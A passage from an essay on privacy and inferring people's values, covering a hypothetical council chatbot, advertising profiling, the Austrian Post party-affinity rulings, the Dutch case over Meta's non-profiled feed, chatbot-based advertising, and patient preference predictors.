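Ruth's refusal stands out because most of her neighbours accepted, so she might blame them. The philosopher Carissa Véliz writes that "Your personal data is not only yours", and argues that nobody has the moral authority to sell their own data because those data contain other people's. Munch and Mainz turn this into the general thesis that people have a duty not to share facts about themselves if someone could use those facts to infer what another person has a right to keep private. They find similar ideas in Rainer Mühlhoff, who holds that users must ensure their data don't help anyone treat others badly, and in Mark MacCarthy, who suggests that the law may have to restrict individual choice when other people's consent does enough economic damage.

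The thesis is most persuasive for identical twins. In one of Munch and Mainz's cases, Peter takes a genetic test and posts online that he is predisposed to heart disease. His twin, Carl, is furious. Carl had taken a similar test years earlier and told nobody, because the result applied to Peter too.

Munch and Mainz disagree about whether inferring something can itself violate the right to privacy, but they agree that the thesis goes too far. If sharing one's data is an unjustified threat to someone else, then under the standard theory of self-defence that person may use necessary and proportionate force to stop it. Suppose Peter gives his bank a lot of information to get a cheaper loan and then defaults. The bank learns from its mistake and refuses a loan to Tom, who resembles Peter in many ways. It would be odd if Tom had been entitled to hack Peter's computer to keep the information from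 the bank.

One could reply that not every duty licenses force, since nobody may drag a friend to a dinner the friend promised to attend. Munch and Mainz hold that privacy rights are enforceable, and it does seem acceptable to snatch your diary back from someone reading it. Still, the argument leaves room for a weaker duty. They allow that a threat to a third party's privacy can be real yet justified, as when someone takes a DNA test for a potentially lethal disorder.

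Munch and Mainz's argument about what people can know fits Ruth's neighbours better. They think it would be unfair to give people duties that depend on facts they can't find out. For example, Miles tells a friend that his brother has been behaving oddly, but avoids mentioning his brother's health. The friend has been reading medical journals and infers a lot about it anyway, which Miles could hardly have known would happen. Genetic tests are different because everyone knows that relatives share genes, and Munch and Mainz accept that this may be why Peter seems to wrong Carl. As more people find out what language models can infer, more cases may come to resemble the twins'. Munch and Mainz also consider people who knowingly supply data for invasive models. They say such people may do wrong by contributing to someone else's wrongdoing, but not by violating anyone's right to privacy.

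A duty on each neighbour would also achieve almost nothing. If one more resident with no objection to the cameras refused inference, the probability for Ruth would fall from 63.2% to 62.8%. Bringing the probability back to 30% would take 210 such people, and a change that large is a job for the council or the law. Munch and Mainz suggest that those who routinely exploit privacy dependencies may have duties not to, and that people may owe one another regulation. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* takes a similar view of the trade in personal data. It blames the failure of opt-out and deletion rights on how data brokers' systems work, not on how people use those rights.

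### Ignoring refusals and still counting refusers

The council could decide not to use refusal as evidence. *I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) shows how a health insurer with an optional fitness app could do this. People who use such apps tend to exercise more, so an insurer could infer that those who decline are unfit and charge them more. In the paper's experiments, predictions for people who withheld data could be almost 20% less favourable than their other details justified. The paper proposes that the insurer use the app's data for customers who share it and, for everyone else, the average for all customers with the same basic details, whether or not they shared. It proves that the best model under this rule predicts at least as well overall as the best one without the app's data, so the insurer can gain from volunteers without penalising those who decline.

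The rule would put the chance that Ruth is against the cameras at 30% instead of 63%. This makes the council less accurate. If it had to guess whether each of the 190 refusers was against the cameras, under the rule it would guess that none were and be wrong about 120. If it used the refusals, it would guess that all were and be wrong about 70. The 30% is also still an estimate of what Ruth thinks. The people Leemann and colleagues consider accept a prediction based on what they did share, whereas a refuser wants no prediction. She would need the council to leave her out altogether and to infer nothing from her request.

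The rule doesn't fix the undercount either. An insurer can calculate a true average because it eventually sees what everyone's treatment costs, including people who declined the app, but the council never learns what refusers think. If it takes its average from the people who accepted, it will get 22%.

It could at least report how much it doesn't know. With 180 known opponents and 190 residents it knows nothing about, the number against the cameras is somewhere between 180 and 370, or 18% to 37%. A quarter falls within that range, so the chatbot's figures can't settle whether to hold a review. An anonymous survey of a random sample could narrow the range without labelling anyone, although some refusers would probably refuse the survey too. (Lawenda's random sample had an easier task, because websites publish their refusals and Lawenda only needed to count them.)

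However, an accurate total lets the council work out how many refusers oppose the cameras, which it couldn't do before. If the survey shows that 300 residents oppose the cameras and the chatbot has identified 180 of them, the other 120 must be among the 190 refusers, which is 63% again. The council can't delete the list of refusers because it needs to know whom to leave alone. It would have to keep the list from whoever handles the survey results and forbid anyone to combine the two.

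A secret ballot would let refusers state their views themselves, so nobody would have to infer them, and it would hide who cast each vote. If everyone voted, all 300 opponents would count. But a ballot settles one question at a time, while the chatbot was supposed to notice dozens of issues that nobody would organise a vote on. Someone could also do the same subtraction with the ballot's result as with the survey's.

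Refusers could instead choose a representative to speak for them on many issues. The representative would have to ask them what they think or guess, and guessing would mean that a person, rather than a machine, was inferring their views. Some refusers might accept this from someone they had chosen and could dismiss. The representative would also have to take into account the 70 refusers who do not object to the cameras.

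Refusers who also ignore the survey and the ballot have arguably chosen not to count, like people who abstain in an election. Leaving them out seems fair to them if they had a real chance to take part, but less fair to the 180 opponents who accepted inference and still lose their review. That is a good reason for the council not to treat the chatbot's 22% as the town's opinion.

### Whether a group estimate wrongs anyone in the group

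"63% of refusers are against the cameras" describes a group of 190 people, and it would stay true if Ruth changed her mind and someone else changed theirs the other way. It's hard to see how it wrongs her if nobody connects it with her. Ram quotes Barocas and Levy, who observe that inferences from similarity go against the intuition that people deserve individual judgement, and also that "there is no way to avoid using generalizations". If every generalisation wronged the people it covered, a hospital would wrong its patients by working out how many of them smoke.

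The problem begins when someone applies the figure to an individual. A council officer who looked up Ruth's refusal and recorded her as a probable opponent of the cameras would be doing what she had asked the council not to do. If the officer did the same for all 190 refusers, 70 of the entries would be wrong. How much the figure alone reveals depends on how far the group agrees. If all 190 refusers opposed the cameras, anyone who read the figure and knew that Ruth had refused would know her opinion for certain, so publishing the figure would be much the same as publishing a list of names.

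Some philosophers hold that groups have privacy rights that are more than the sum of their members' rights. This is easier to believe of a family or a congregation than of 190 people who have nothing in common except a chatbot setting. They could still be harmed as a group, for instance if the police began to treat refusal as a sign of something to hide. But the council wanted to know how many residents object to the cameras, and it can learn that from a survey without calculating a separate figure for refusers.

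## Profiling for advertising and recommendations, and the right to refuse it

Austria's postal service labelled real people much as the invented council officer labels Ruth a probable opponent of street cameras. It calculated how likely they were to favour particular political parties and kept the results with their addresses. Companies that sell advertising want to know whom to show it to, so they have a reason to turn a fact about a group into a label for each person in it.

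### From likes to labels

In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* that a model could infer such a label from Facebook likes alone. They used the likes of about 58,000 American volunteers who had also given details about themselves. Their model reduced each person's likes to 100 numbers, learned from some of the volunteers how those numbers related to traits such as religion and party, and predicted the traits of the others. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the model could tell which was which 85% of the time. Given a gay man and a straight man, it was right 88% of the time, although fewer than 5% of the gay users had connected with explicitly gay groups on Facebook. Most of the useful likes revealed little individually, such as liking curly fries, which was associated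 with high intelligence.

The 85% overstates how accurately a company could label a single customer, because the company has no second customer from the other party for comparison. If each party's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, the best cut-off would label about 77% of people correctly in a population split evenly between the two parties. If only a quarter of people supported a party, nearly half of those the same cut-off labelled as supporters would not be supporters.

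Two years later Kosinski and Stillwell, with Wu Youyou, compared how well a similar model and people who knew the volunteers could predict the volunteers' own answers to a personality questionnaire. With about 70 likes, the model's predictions matched those answers more closely than a typical friend's did, and with about 300, more closely than a spouse's. The questionnaire measured personality traits such as sociability, not values, but the result makes it harder to assume that a company knows Ruth less well than Dan does.

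### Exposure, false attribution, manipulation and exclusion

Labels of this kind can hurt people in at least four ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

An inference can expose something private about a person, and it can do more harm if it is correct. In July 2021 *The Pillar*, an American newsletter about the Catholic Church, obtained commercially available records of phone activity. The records didn't include names, but the newsletter matched one phone to a senior priest by the places it had been, and reported that its owner regularly used a gay dating app. The priest resigned.

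In cases of false attribution, the problem is that the label is wrong. A lawyer sued the Austrian postal service for marking him as a likely supporter of a party he was ashamed to be linked with. Correcting the label would help him, but a more accurate model would not have helped the priest.

Manipulation requires someone to act on the inference. In a 2017 study, Sandra Matz, Kosinski and two colleagues advertised a beauty retailer to women on Facebook, using likes to identify which women were outgoing and which were reserved. They ran one advertisement for outgoing women, about dancing as if no one was watching, and another for reserved women, about how beauty doesn't have to shout. Women who saw the advertisement meant for their type were about 50% more likely to buy than those who saw the other one. But the campaign reached about 3.1 million women and produced only about 390 purchases.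 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson also objected that Facebook's software had chosen which women within each group saw which advertisement, so the result may partly reflect differences between the women. It also isn't obvious that showing a cheerful slogan to cheerful people is manipulation. The word fits better when an advertiser looks for a buyer's weakness without the buyer knowing, and the same technique could be used for that.

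Exclusion is hard to notice because people don't see the advertisements they are excluded from. In October 2016 Julia Angwin and Terry Parris Jr. of the news organisation ProPublica bought a Facebook advertisement aimed at house hunters. They excluded anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people, and Facebook approved the advertisement within 15 minutes. Facebook had assigned these affinities from the pages and posts users liked, without asking their race, and it pointed out that affinity is not the same as race. That is true, but a Black family excluded because of an assigned affinity would still miss an advertisement for a flat. In 2022 Meta settled a US Justice Department case over housing advertisements and agreed to change how it delivers them.

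Someone who refuses profiling would object to the label even if none of these four harms followed. The harms give her a reason to refuse as a precaution, since a company that doesn't label people can't cause any of them. But narrower rules can also prevent some of the harms. For example, a ban on excluding people from housing advertisements would still let Facebook recommend a choir to someone who likes singing.

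### Austrian Post and the party label

The Austrian case comes closer than any of those examples to an inference that nobody used. From 2017 Österreichische Post, the postal service, collected information on Austrians' political affinities, according to *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. The company inferred these affinities without asking people how they voted. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems explains in *No non-material damages for GDPR violations (C-300/21)?* that the company held the names, addresses and dates of birth of millions of people, and that an algorithm combined these with statistics to calculate how close each person was to each party. The company wanted to sell the results for election advertising.

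The claimant, a lawyer, asked the company what data it held on him and learned that it had assigned him a high affinity for the right-wing populist Freedom Party (FPÖ). The company had not passed this on to anyone. VKI's *EuGH stärkt Verbraucherrechte im Datenschutz* (2023), a statement from an Austrian consumer association, gives the reason: he had put himself on the Robinson list, a register of people who don't want advertising by post. Registering kept the company from sharing the label but not from calculating it.

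He asked for an order to stop the processing and for €1,000 in damages. He said the label was insulting, shameful and damaging to his reputation, and that it had left him angry, less trusting and feeling exposed. The first two courts granted the order but refused the damages, because they thought his feelings were not serious enough to merit compensation.

The Austrian Supreme Court agreed that the processing was unlawful. *Landmark ruling of the European Court of Justice on compensation* (2023), by the law firm CMS, reports that the court held the calculated affinity to be sensitive data under the GDPR because it attributed a political opinion to him, so the company needed his explicit consent. The court did not have to decide whether he supported the FPÖ. In a related ruling published on JUSLINE, an online legal database, the Federal Administrative Court also treated party affinities as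 sensitive data, even though the company had by then deleted its labels for the person in that case.

The question of damages was harder to settle. In April 2021 the Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a breach of the GDPR is enough for compensation, and whether a country's courts may require a minimum level of seriousness. The Court of Justice's Advocate General, who advises the judges, saw no objection to a minimum. In May 2023 the judges ruled that a breach alone is not enough, because a claimant must also show that it caused some damage. But they rejected a minimum level of seriousness for that damage, partly because judges in different countries would set it in different places.

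That strengthened the lawyer's argument but won him no award, since the Court of Justice interprets EU law and then sends the case back. His main difficulty also remained. Wurmnest (2023), in *Damage or no Damage*, complains that the judges never said when grief or a feeling of exposure amounts to damage. Wurmnest would consider the kind of data and the objective consequences, and would require the claimant to prove "a real and certain emotional harm". Under that test, a claimant may get nothing for a label that stayed in a company's database. CMS thought mere annoyance might be enough.

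Schrems compares the label to being called a Nazi in public, and suggests that many people would find the marketing list at least as disturbing because it looks like a factual assessment. The comparison is only partly persuasive. A company's figure does look like the result of a calculation, unlike a shouted insult. But much of the damage an insult does to someone's reputation comes from other people hearing it, and nobody had bought the lawyer's label.

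The case is therefore limited evidence about inference alone. The lawyer was distressed before anyone had used the label, even though it stayed within the company. However, he also rejected the label itself. Had the company marked him as close to the party he actually votes for, he would not have been insulted, and perhaps only the feeling of exposure would have remained. His claim doesn't show how much of his distress came from that feeling. The company was also trying to make money from him rather than help him, and because he was suing for damages, he had some reason to describe his feelings as strongly as possible. The legal finding is clearer evidence than his distress, because an Austrian court condemned the calculation itself without requiring that anyone had seen or used the result.

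In a June 2026 ruling on the resulting fine, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, VwGH (2026), recounts that a company's data protection staff examined the party-affinity figures it held, wrongly concluded that they weren't personal data, and so never asked whether they were sensitive. The published extract doesn't name the company, but the facts fit Austrian Post. The company had recorded the figure against one man's name so that a party could write to him, which made it personal data. The mistake is understandable, because a figure that comes from age and district seems to describe everyone of that age in that district, much as 63% described all 190 refusers in the town with the cameras. The judges still held the company grossly negligent, but when setting the fine they counted in its favour that it had looked into the matter.

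The data protection authority began investigating Austrian Post in January 2019 after press reports, and fined it €18 million that year. Post & Parcel's *Austrian Post fined €18 million for selling customer data* notes that the fine also covered the use of data on how often people received parcels and moved house. 2B Advice's *Data protection violations in direct marketing* (2025) reports that the Federal Administrative Court later reduced it to €16 million. Holzhofer's database of fines, in *13 Mio. Euro Bußgeld gegen Ö Aktiengesellschaft* (2026), lists a €13 million fine against an "Ö" company over party affinities. The entry has the same date as the June 2026 ruling, so this is almost certainly the latest figure for Austrian Post. An order that the VwGH mentions in passing is more useful than the fine to people who refuse profiling. It forbids the company to process party affinities for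 marketing without consent, and the court upheld it in December 2021.

### What European law lets people refuse

The lawyer won his order under the rules on sensitive data, but the GDPR also gives people a right to object. The EU's AI Act bans some inferences from biometric data.

| Rule | What people can refuse, or what it forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 21, for direct marketing | Any profiling connected with the marketing; no reason needed | Profiling for other purposes |
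| GDPR Article 21, otherwise | Profiling that rests on the company's own legitimate interests or on a public task | The company may show compelling grounds to continue; profiling under consent or a contract falls outside |
| GDPR Article 22 | Decisions with serious effects that software makes alone | Most estimates that lead to no such decision |
| GDPR Article 9 | Use of data revealing politics, religion, health, sexuality and a few other matters, without explicit consent or another listed exception | Everything not on the list |
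| AI Act Article 5, biometric categories | Deducing politics, beliefs, race, union membership or sexuality from a person's biometric data | The same deduction from purchases or messages |
| AI Act Article 5, emotions | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Other settings, and medical or safety uses |

The right to object to marketing also covers profiling "to the extent that it is related to such direct marketing", so a company that receives an objection has to stop drawing conclusions about the person for marketing as well as stop sending her advertisements. A letter to Austrian Post citing Article 21 should therefore have stopped the profiling, which an entry on the Robinson list did not. But the company may have another use for the same conclusions. If a food shop also profiles its customers to plan its stock, an objection to marketing doesn't stop that profiling, and a customer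 who objects to it has to give reasons relating to her own situation. "I don't want anyone to know what I value" is a reason, but it isn't clear that a regulator would find it particular enough to outweigh the shop's interest.

Companies also dispute what counts as direct marketing. According to the BBC, Meta argued in O'Carroll's case that advertisers could only target groups of at least 100 people, so its advertisements were not aimed at individuals and she had no right to object. Austrian Post relied on the same idea, that a statement about a large enough group is not about any individual in it. The UK's data protection regulator disagreed with Meta. Because Meta settled, no judge decided the point, and other users can't rely on O'Carroll's agreement.

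Article 22 of the GDPR offers less protection than it seems to, because it covers decisions, such as refusing a loan, and a label in a database is not normally a decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that a German credit agency makes a decision when it calculates a score on which a lender relies heavily. Under that ruling, Article 22 can apply to an inference itself, but only when the inference leads to a serious consequence.

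People who have refused nothing get the most protection from Article 9, because it bans processing by default. The Court of Justice has read it broadly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of an official's partner can count as processing sensitive data, since the name may reveal the official's sexual orientation. In 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, it held that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. At least as a matter of law, these rulings together reject the Inference Principle that Mainz defends for a short list of subjects, since a company that lawfully holds a fact may still not be free to draw a conclusion from it.

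But the list wasn't written with values in mind. "Philosophical beliefs" might cover a customer's principled objection to eating animals, but it would be a stretch to include thrift or ambition. An estimate of how much someone cared about security would probably fall outside the list unless it revealed their politics. Hardly any of the 19 values in Schwartz's questionnaire appear in Article 9 under similar names. The law reasonably gives priority to subjects over which people have faced persecution and discrimination. Someone who objects to every estimate of her values, though, gets less protection for the values themselves than for the politics and religion that people might infer from them.

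The AI Act's bans, which have applied since February 2025, resemble a refuser's position more closely than anything in the GDPR. They prohibit inferring certain things from certain kinds of data, even with consent. A company in the EU may not sort people into likely Democrats and Republicans by their faces, even if it does so accurately and the people don't mind. The Act makes some exceptions, including for labelling or filtering sets of lawfully acquired biometric data. The ban on inferring emotions at work applies even if a worker wants her employer to know when she is tired and sad, unless the system has a medical or safety purpose. However, the European Commission's guidelines treat this ban as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data such as faces and voices, so software may still infer from a worker's typed messages that she is miserable. Neither ban would have applied to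 Austrian Post, which used addresses and ages.

Some of these rules may change under the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. A leaked draft would have limited the protection of sensitive data to data that reveal a trait directly, which would have excluded most inferences, including the party affinities, but the Commission dropped that part before publication. The published proposal would let companies rely on their legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems, but people would have an unconditional right to object, without having to argue about their particular situation as they do now. The proposal would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information about someone would not count as personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying them. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged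 lawmakers to reject that change. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to the amendments, and either can rewrite them.

Colorado, by contrast, regulates inferences explicitly. Its privacy rules, in force since July 2023, define a "sensitive data inference" as a conclusion that a company uses to indicate a trait such as religion, health or sexual orientation. In the rules' example, location data showing a visit to a mosque become sensitive when a company uses them to infer someone's religion. The company needs consent unless the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer and the company uses the inference for nothing else, shares it with nobody, and deletes it within 24 hours.

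Colorado's rule would suit the chatbot user who would allow an inference in one chat and then have it forgotten. It doesn't protect someone who refuses the inference altogether during those 24 hours, because it restricts keeping and sharing the conclusion. The state's list of sensitive traits also omits political opinions, so a company there could infer people's party affinities without asking for consent under this rule. Colorado residents can opt out of targeted advertising and of profiling for certain important decisions.

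### A feed that kept changing back

Even after people opt out, the company might not keep that setting. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, took Meta to court over this.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Users must be able to reach the choice directly and easily from where they see the recommendations. Facebook and Instagram had such a version, a chronological feed. A platform can show someone the latest posts from accounts they follow without inferring anything about them, because it already has a record of which accounts those are. But Golunova (2025) explains in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* that Meta did not display the option prominently and returned users to the profiled feed when they closed the app. Fabbri writes in *Ineffective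 by design* that this could also happen when users moved between parts of the app.

Bits of Freedom and other European groups complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. After talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom asked the Amsterdam District Court for urgent measures ahead of the Dutch elections on 29 October. On 2 October the court ruled largely in its favour. The judge reasoned that someone who has switched profiling off does not make "a deliberate choice to undo that selection" by tapping another section. The court also treated the reverting setting as a dark pattern, because having to choose again at every visit wears people down.

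It gave Meta two weeks to make two changes for users in the Netherlands. Meta had to keep a user's choice of a feed without profiling when the user changed section or reopened the app. It also had to make that choice easy to find in several places where it wasn't, including the Facebook homepage and Reels, its short videos. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

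Meta argued that any measures should lapse after the elections and that it would need six to twelve months to make the changes. Fabbri reads the two arguments as a sign that Meta did not intend to comply. That is a guess about motive, and lawyers often make alternative arguments. Still, if the court had accepted both, the measures would have lapsed before any user saw the changes.

Meta appealed, and on 28 October, the day before the elections, the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year. Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026 for all but about 4% of users, who would have to wait until mid-March while it fixed bugs. Shortly before the appeal hearing, it withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, saying it still disagreed but would argue the point in full proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) therefore dealt mainly with urgency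 and penalties in its judgment of 10 March. The judges held that the matter was still urgent after the elections because users' freedom to gather information doesn't depend on an election. They also noted that 4% is a small share of users but a significant number of people.

The judges raised the maximum penalty Meta would owe if it did not comply from €5 million to €10 million, because they thought the old maximum was too weak an incentive for a company of Meta's means. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days, instead of 50 under the old one. The only sum the judgment ordered Meta to pay outright was €4,697 in legal costs.

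Bits of Freedom did not win on every point. It argued that Instagram users on iPhones would not realise that a small "v" next to "For You" led to the other feed, but the judges thought that most people recognise the sign for a menu. It also complained that people who turned profiling off got an interface without some essential functions, but neither court ruled on this because Bits of Freedom had not based a claim on it. Unfortunately, the case therefore does not settle how much worse the alternative may be, and a platform can comply with a refusal while still making it unpleasant.

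Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (August 2026) concludes, after months of testing, that Meta now appears to comply with all the orders. This is fairly good evidence because it comes from Meta's opponent. Meta often shows different users different versions of the same screen, so the testers couldn't always tell an experiment from a bug or a breach. They still dispute whether Meta made every change in time. Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine how the lower courts applied the law. Fabbri points out that if Meta wins, Dutch users may get back the version that the rest of the EU has.

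Even a complete victory would bring only modest gains for people who refuse profiling. It would establish the principle that a refusal should last until the person who made it withdraws it. But the orders cover only how Meta may rank posts for these people, and do not stop it from drawing conclusions about them for other purposes, such as advertising. Fabbri wonders whether users will take up the choice, which may depend on how much worse they find a feed without personalisation.

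### Advertisements from conversations

People's conversations with a chatbot reveal more about them than their likes and addresses do. In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its other services. In the company's example, someone who chats about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, politics, health, sexual orientation or a few similar subjects to choose advertisements. These subjects are close to the sensitive categories in Article 9, although Meta excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea from the launch.

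Users elsewhere had no setting to keep their conversations from being used this way. They could adjust the topics of the advertisements they saw, but, as with Instagram's list of interests, this meant telling Meta more about what they liked. The only way to refuse was to avoid the assistant altogether, which made refusal harder than in most cases.

OpenAI gave users more ways to refuse when it began testing advertisements on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans in the United States. It chose advertisements using the current conversation, past chats and users' responses to earlier advertisements. Someone looking up recipes might see an advertisement for meal kits. Users could turn personalisation off and delete the data behind it. ChatGPT could then still use the current conversation to choose advertisements, but not anything else they had told it. People on the free plan could also decline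 advertisements in return for fewer free messages a day. OpenAI said it would not place advertisements near sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

Showing a meal kit advert to someone who asks for a recipe hardly requires an opinion about them. It is like advertising saucepans in a cookery magazine, and some refusers may not object to it. Personalising from months of chats requires the software to distinguish remarks that reveal a lasting interest from those about, say, a present for a nephew. Excluding politics and health from the permitted subjects doesn't change this much. A user who has spent the winter asking about second-hand clothes, train journeys and repairing a toaster has said nothing about politics, but her questions suggest environmental values that an advertiser of electric cars would want to target.

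In the EU, Article 21 should let such a user object to profiling for these advertisements, if they count as direct marketing. Meta disputed that Facebook's advertisements did, and a company could argue the same about advertisements in a chatbot. In most other places she depends on the settings the company provides, which mostly control how it uses its conclusions about her. If she turns off personalised advertising in ChatGPT but leaves memory on, she has told OpenAI not to use her past chats to target advertisements. ChatGPT can still use them to work out what she cares about, and may mention it when she asks where to go on holiday.

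## Preferences about being predicted

Unlike a ChatGPT user, an unconscious patient can't object to having their values inferred, but somebody still has to decide whether to put the patient on a ventilator. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital could not decide for themselves when a key decision was due. Relatives usually decide for them and try to choose what the patient would have chosen, a rule known as substituted judgement. In tests using hypothetical cases, relatives get the patient's wishes wrong about a third of the time.

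The patient preference predictor is a proposed algorithm for guessing which treatment a patient would want. Its supporters hope it will be more accurate than relatives, and its only purpose would be to give patients the treatment they want. It is therefore one of the few real proposals that come close to an inference that is accurate, private and helpful, but some people say they would still rather not have it.

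### Other patients' answers and the patient's own emails

Annette Rid and David Wendler set out the population version in 2014. Researchers would ask many people about their age, religion, education and so on, and which treatments they would want in various illnesses. For an unconscious patient, the software would report what similar people had said they wanted. Funer and Hempeler describe three roles Rid and Wendler had in mind. Doctors and relatives could use the prediction as an aid to discussion, follow it unless the relatives objected, or follow it unless there was a compelling reason to think it wrong. The software is meant for cases that medicine alone can't settle, such as pneumonia in someone with moderate Alzheimer's disease.

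Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, discusses the case of Mr T, an 88-year-old Black man whose throat cancer has spread to his brain. He can't speak or swallow and has no family or friends. One of his doctors has read that Black patients tend to want more treatment at the end of life, and asks whether Mr T would therefore want a feeding tube and an opening in his windpipe. Sharadin accepts that doctors may sometimes use such predictions, but points out that nobody has a principled way to decide which facts should go into them. Most people would let these predictions take account of a patient's religion, but probably not whether he prefers basketball to American football, even if that predicted his wishes just as well.

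In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend their plan to build a personalised version by further training a language model on one patient's emails, blog posts, medical records or interviews until it works as a "digital psychological twin". They have not finished building it. Other researchers, including two critics of the plan, have made a prototype by somewhat different methods. It was correct up to 70.6% of the time, about as often as relatives are.

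Defenders say that both versions serve the autonomy of an unconscious patient. They mean that the patient's life goes on, or ends, in a way that fits the values the patient held, even though the patient can't make the decision. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, the original proposal for the personalised version, describes this as the view that what matters is to "get the right answer". It contrasts this with the view that the means matter too, so that a prediction should rest only on information the patient would regard as relevant. The personalised version should do better by that standard, because Mr T's own letters are a more acceptable basis than his race.

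Earp and colleagues also want their model to infer a patient's deeper values rather than predict the choice the patient would actually have made. If someone always turned down injections because of a morbid fear of needles, the model should discount the fear. This is value learning in the full sense, and it may give better answers, but a refuser would presumably mind it more than a table of what other 88-year-olds want.

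### Adam and his mother

Mainz, whose Inference Principle lets people infer what they like from facts they legitimately hold, might seem an unlikely critic of any of this. But that principle concerns privacy rights, and an inference that violates none of them could still be a poor way to respect someone's autonomy. Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, argues roughly as follows:

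1. Many people have second-order preferences, meaning preferences about how others predict which treatment they would want.
2. Respect for autonomy gives doctors reason to honour these preferences, just as it gives them reason to honour preferences about treatment.
3. Without evidence of which a patient holds more strongly, there is no principled reason to put the preference about treatment first.
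4. Using the predictor on everyone by default may therefore violate autonomy as much as choosing a treatment without regard to what the patient wants.

The first step is well supported. Many people, for instance, worry about burdening their families with a hard decision, and some care more about sparing them that burden than about what the family decides. A religious man might want a predictor to consider his faith but not his ethnicity.

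Mainz illustrates the third step with Adam, who has a severe brain haemorrhage. Adam hasn't spoken to his mother for years and feels strongly that she should have no say in his treatment. She is convinced that he would not want to stay on life support, and all his other relatives are convinced that he would. She is right, but Adam never signed anything or told anyone. If the doctors exclude her, as he wanted, they will follow the other relatives and keep him on life support, which he didn't want. If they go by his wish about treatment alone, which a predictor might reveal, they will withdraw life support. Mainz thinks it would be worse to go against Adam's wish about his mother than to go against his wish about treatment.

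The example shows that the two sorts of preference can conflict, but Adam does not object to the predictor. If it correctly predicted his wish from his age and religion, the doctors could follow the prediction, ignore his mother and satisfy both of his preferences. If Adam felt about software as he does about his mother, honouring his objection would leave the doctors with only his relatives to rely on. The relatives are wrong about his wish, so he would stay on a machine he would have wanted switched off.

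That is a large sacrifice, and whether it is justified depends on how much Adam minds being predicted. Mainz allows for this by limiting the third step to cases where there is no evidence about how strong the patient's preferences are. But there usually is some evidence, because most people care more about whether they live or die than about whose guess decided it. The defenders whom Mainz is answering cite a survey in which most patients put getting the right treatment first. The objection still applies to some patients who have the opposite priority, because a hospital that uses the predictor on everyone will override their preference without knowing it.

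### Who the 15% are

Mainz writes that roughly 15% of patients would prefer doctors not to use the predictor. The figure comes from a survey that Wendler and three colleagues published in 2016. They asked patients at a Washington, DC, hospital and its clinics to imagine that a car accident had left them unable to make treatment decisions, and that doctors could look up which treatments "people like you" would want. Of the 1,169 patients who returned the questionnaire, 1,135 gave usable answers.

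| How doctors should use the prediction | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Give it to the family, who then decide | 54.1% |
| Follow it unless the family disagrees | 17.7% |
| Follow it even if the family disagrees | 7.1% |
| Not at all; the family should help decide without it | 15.2% |
| Some other way | about 6% |

These percentages leave out the roughly one in six people who skipped the question. If all of them were against the predictor, opposition would be nearly 30%. Answers also depended on the wording. When the survey first described the predictor, 45% thought it sounded like a bad idea. Only about 15% rejected it for themselves in the next questions, which mentioned that it might ease the family's stress and make the right treatment more likely.

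The 15% chose to have their family help decide, and a family usually decides by working out what the patient would want, so this figure is not the share of people who refuse to have their values inferred. Someone who wanted nobody to infer anything would have had to write in another answer. When the researchers asked for reasons, nearly all the opponents who gave one said that the prediction would be wrong because they were unique, or that their family already knew what they wanted. Several worried about stereotypes, and one pointed out that being a "Hispanic, Catholic gay man with a low income" didn't mean wanting what other such men want. The researchers counted only the worries about stereotypes as objections in principle, and even these are about what the inference is based on. A personalised predictor might satisfy many of the opponents.

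Mainz uses the figure differently, and seems to argue that majority support for prediction isn't enough to justify predicting for everyone. If 15% of patients didn't want life support, defenders of the predictor would presumably try to find out which patients those were, rather than put everyone on it because the other 85% wanted it. This is a fair point, though a hospital has to do something with patients it knows nothing about, and going with the majority is roughly what a predictor would do too.

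### Whether a wish about the method concerns one's own life

The paper Mainz was answering, by E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler, already gave a reason to put treatment first. Respecting people's autonomy, they argue, means letting their own values determine how their lives go, and people care deeply about many things that aren't part of their lives. Their example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagines meeting a stranger on a train and coming to strongly want her to succeed in life. Helping her later would do nothing for Parfit's autonomy. Similarly, the reasoning someone uses to choose a breathing tube for a patient isn't part of the patient's life in the way the tube itself is.

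They apply this to a woman called Tilquin, who is unconscious after a car crash. She wasn't proud of where she was born and didn't want anyone to consider it when making decisions for her. The predictor has a 75% chance of matching her wishes if her surrogate, Suarez, tells the technician her birthplace, and a 55% chance otherwise. Suarez has a real dilemma, but on their view only one side of it concerns autonomy, while the other concerns respect for a wish about procedure. They accept that a strong enough wish of this sort can take priority, and that a patient's opposition to the predictor is a reason not to use it.

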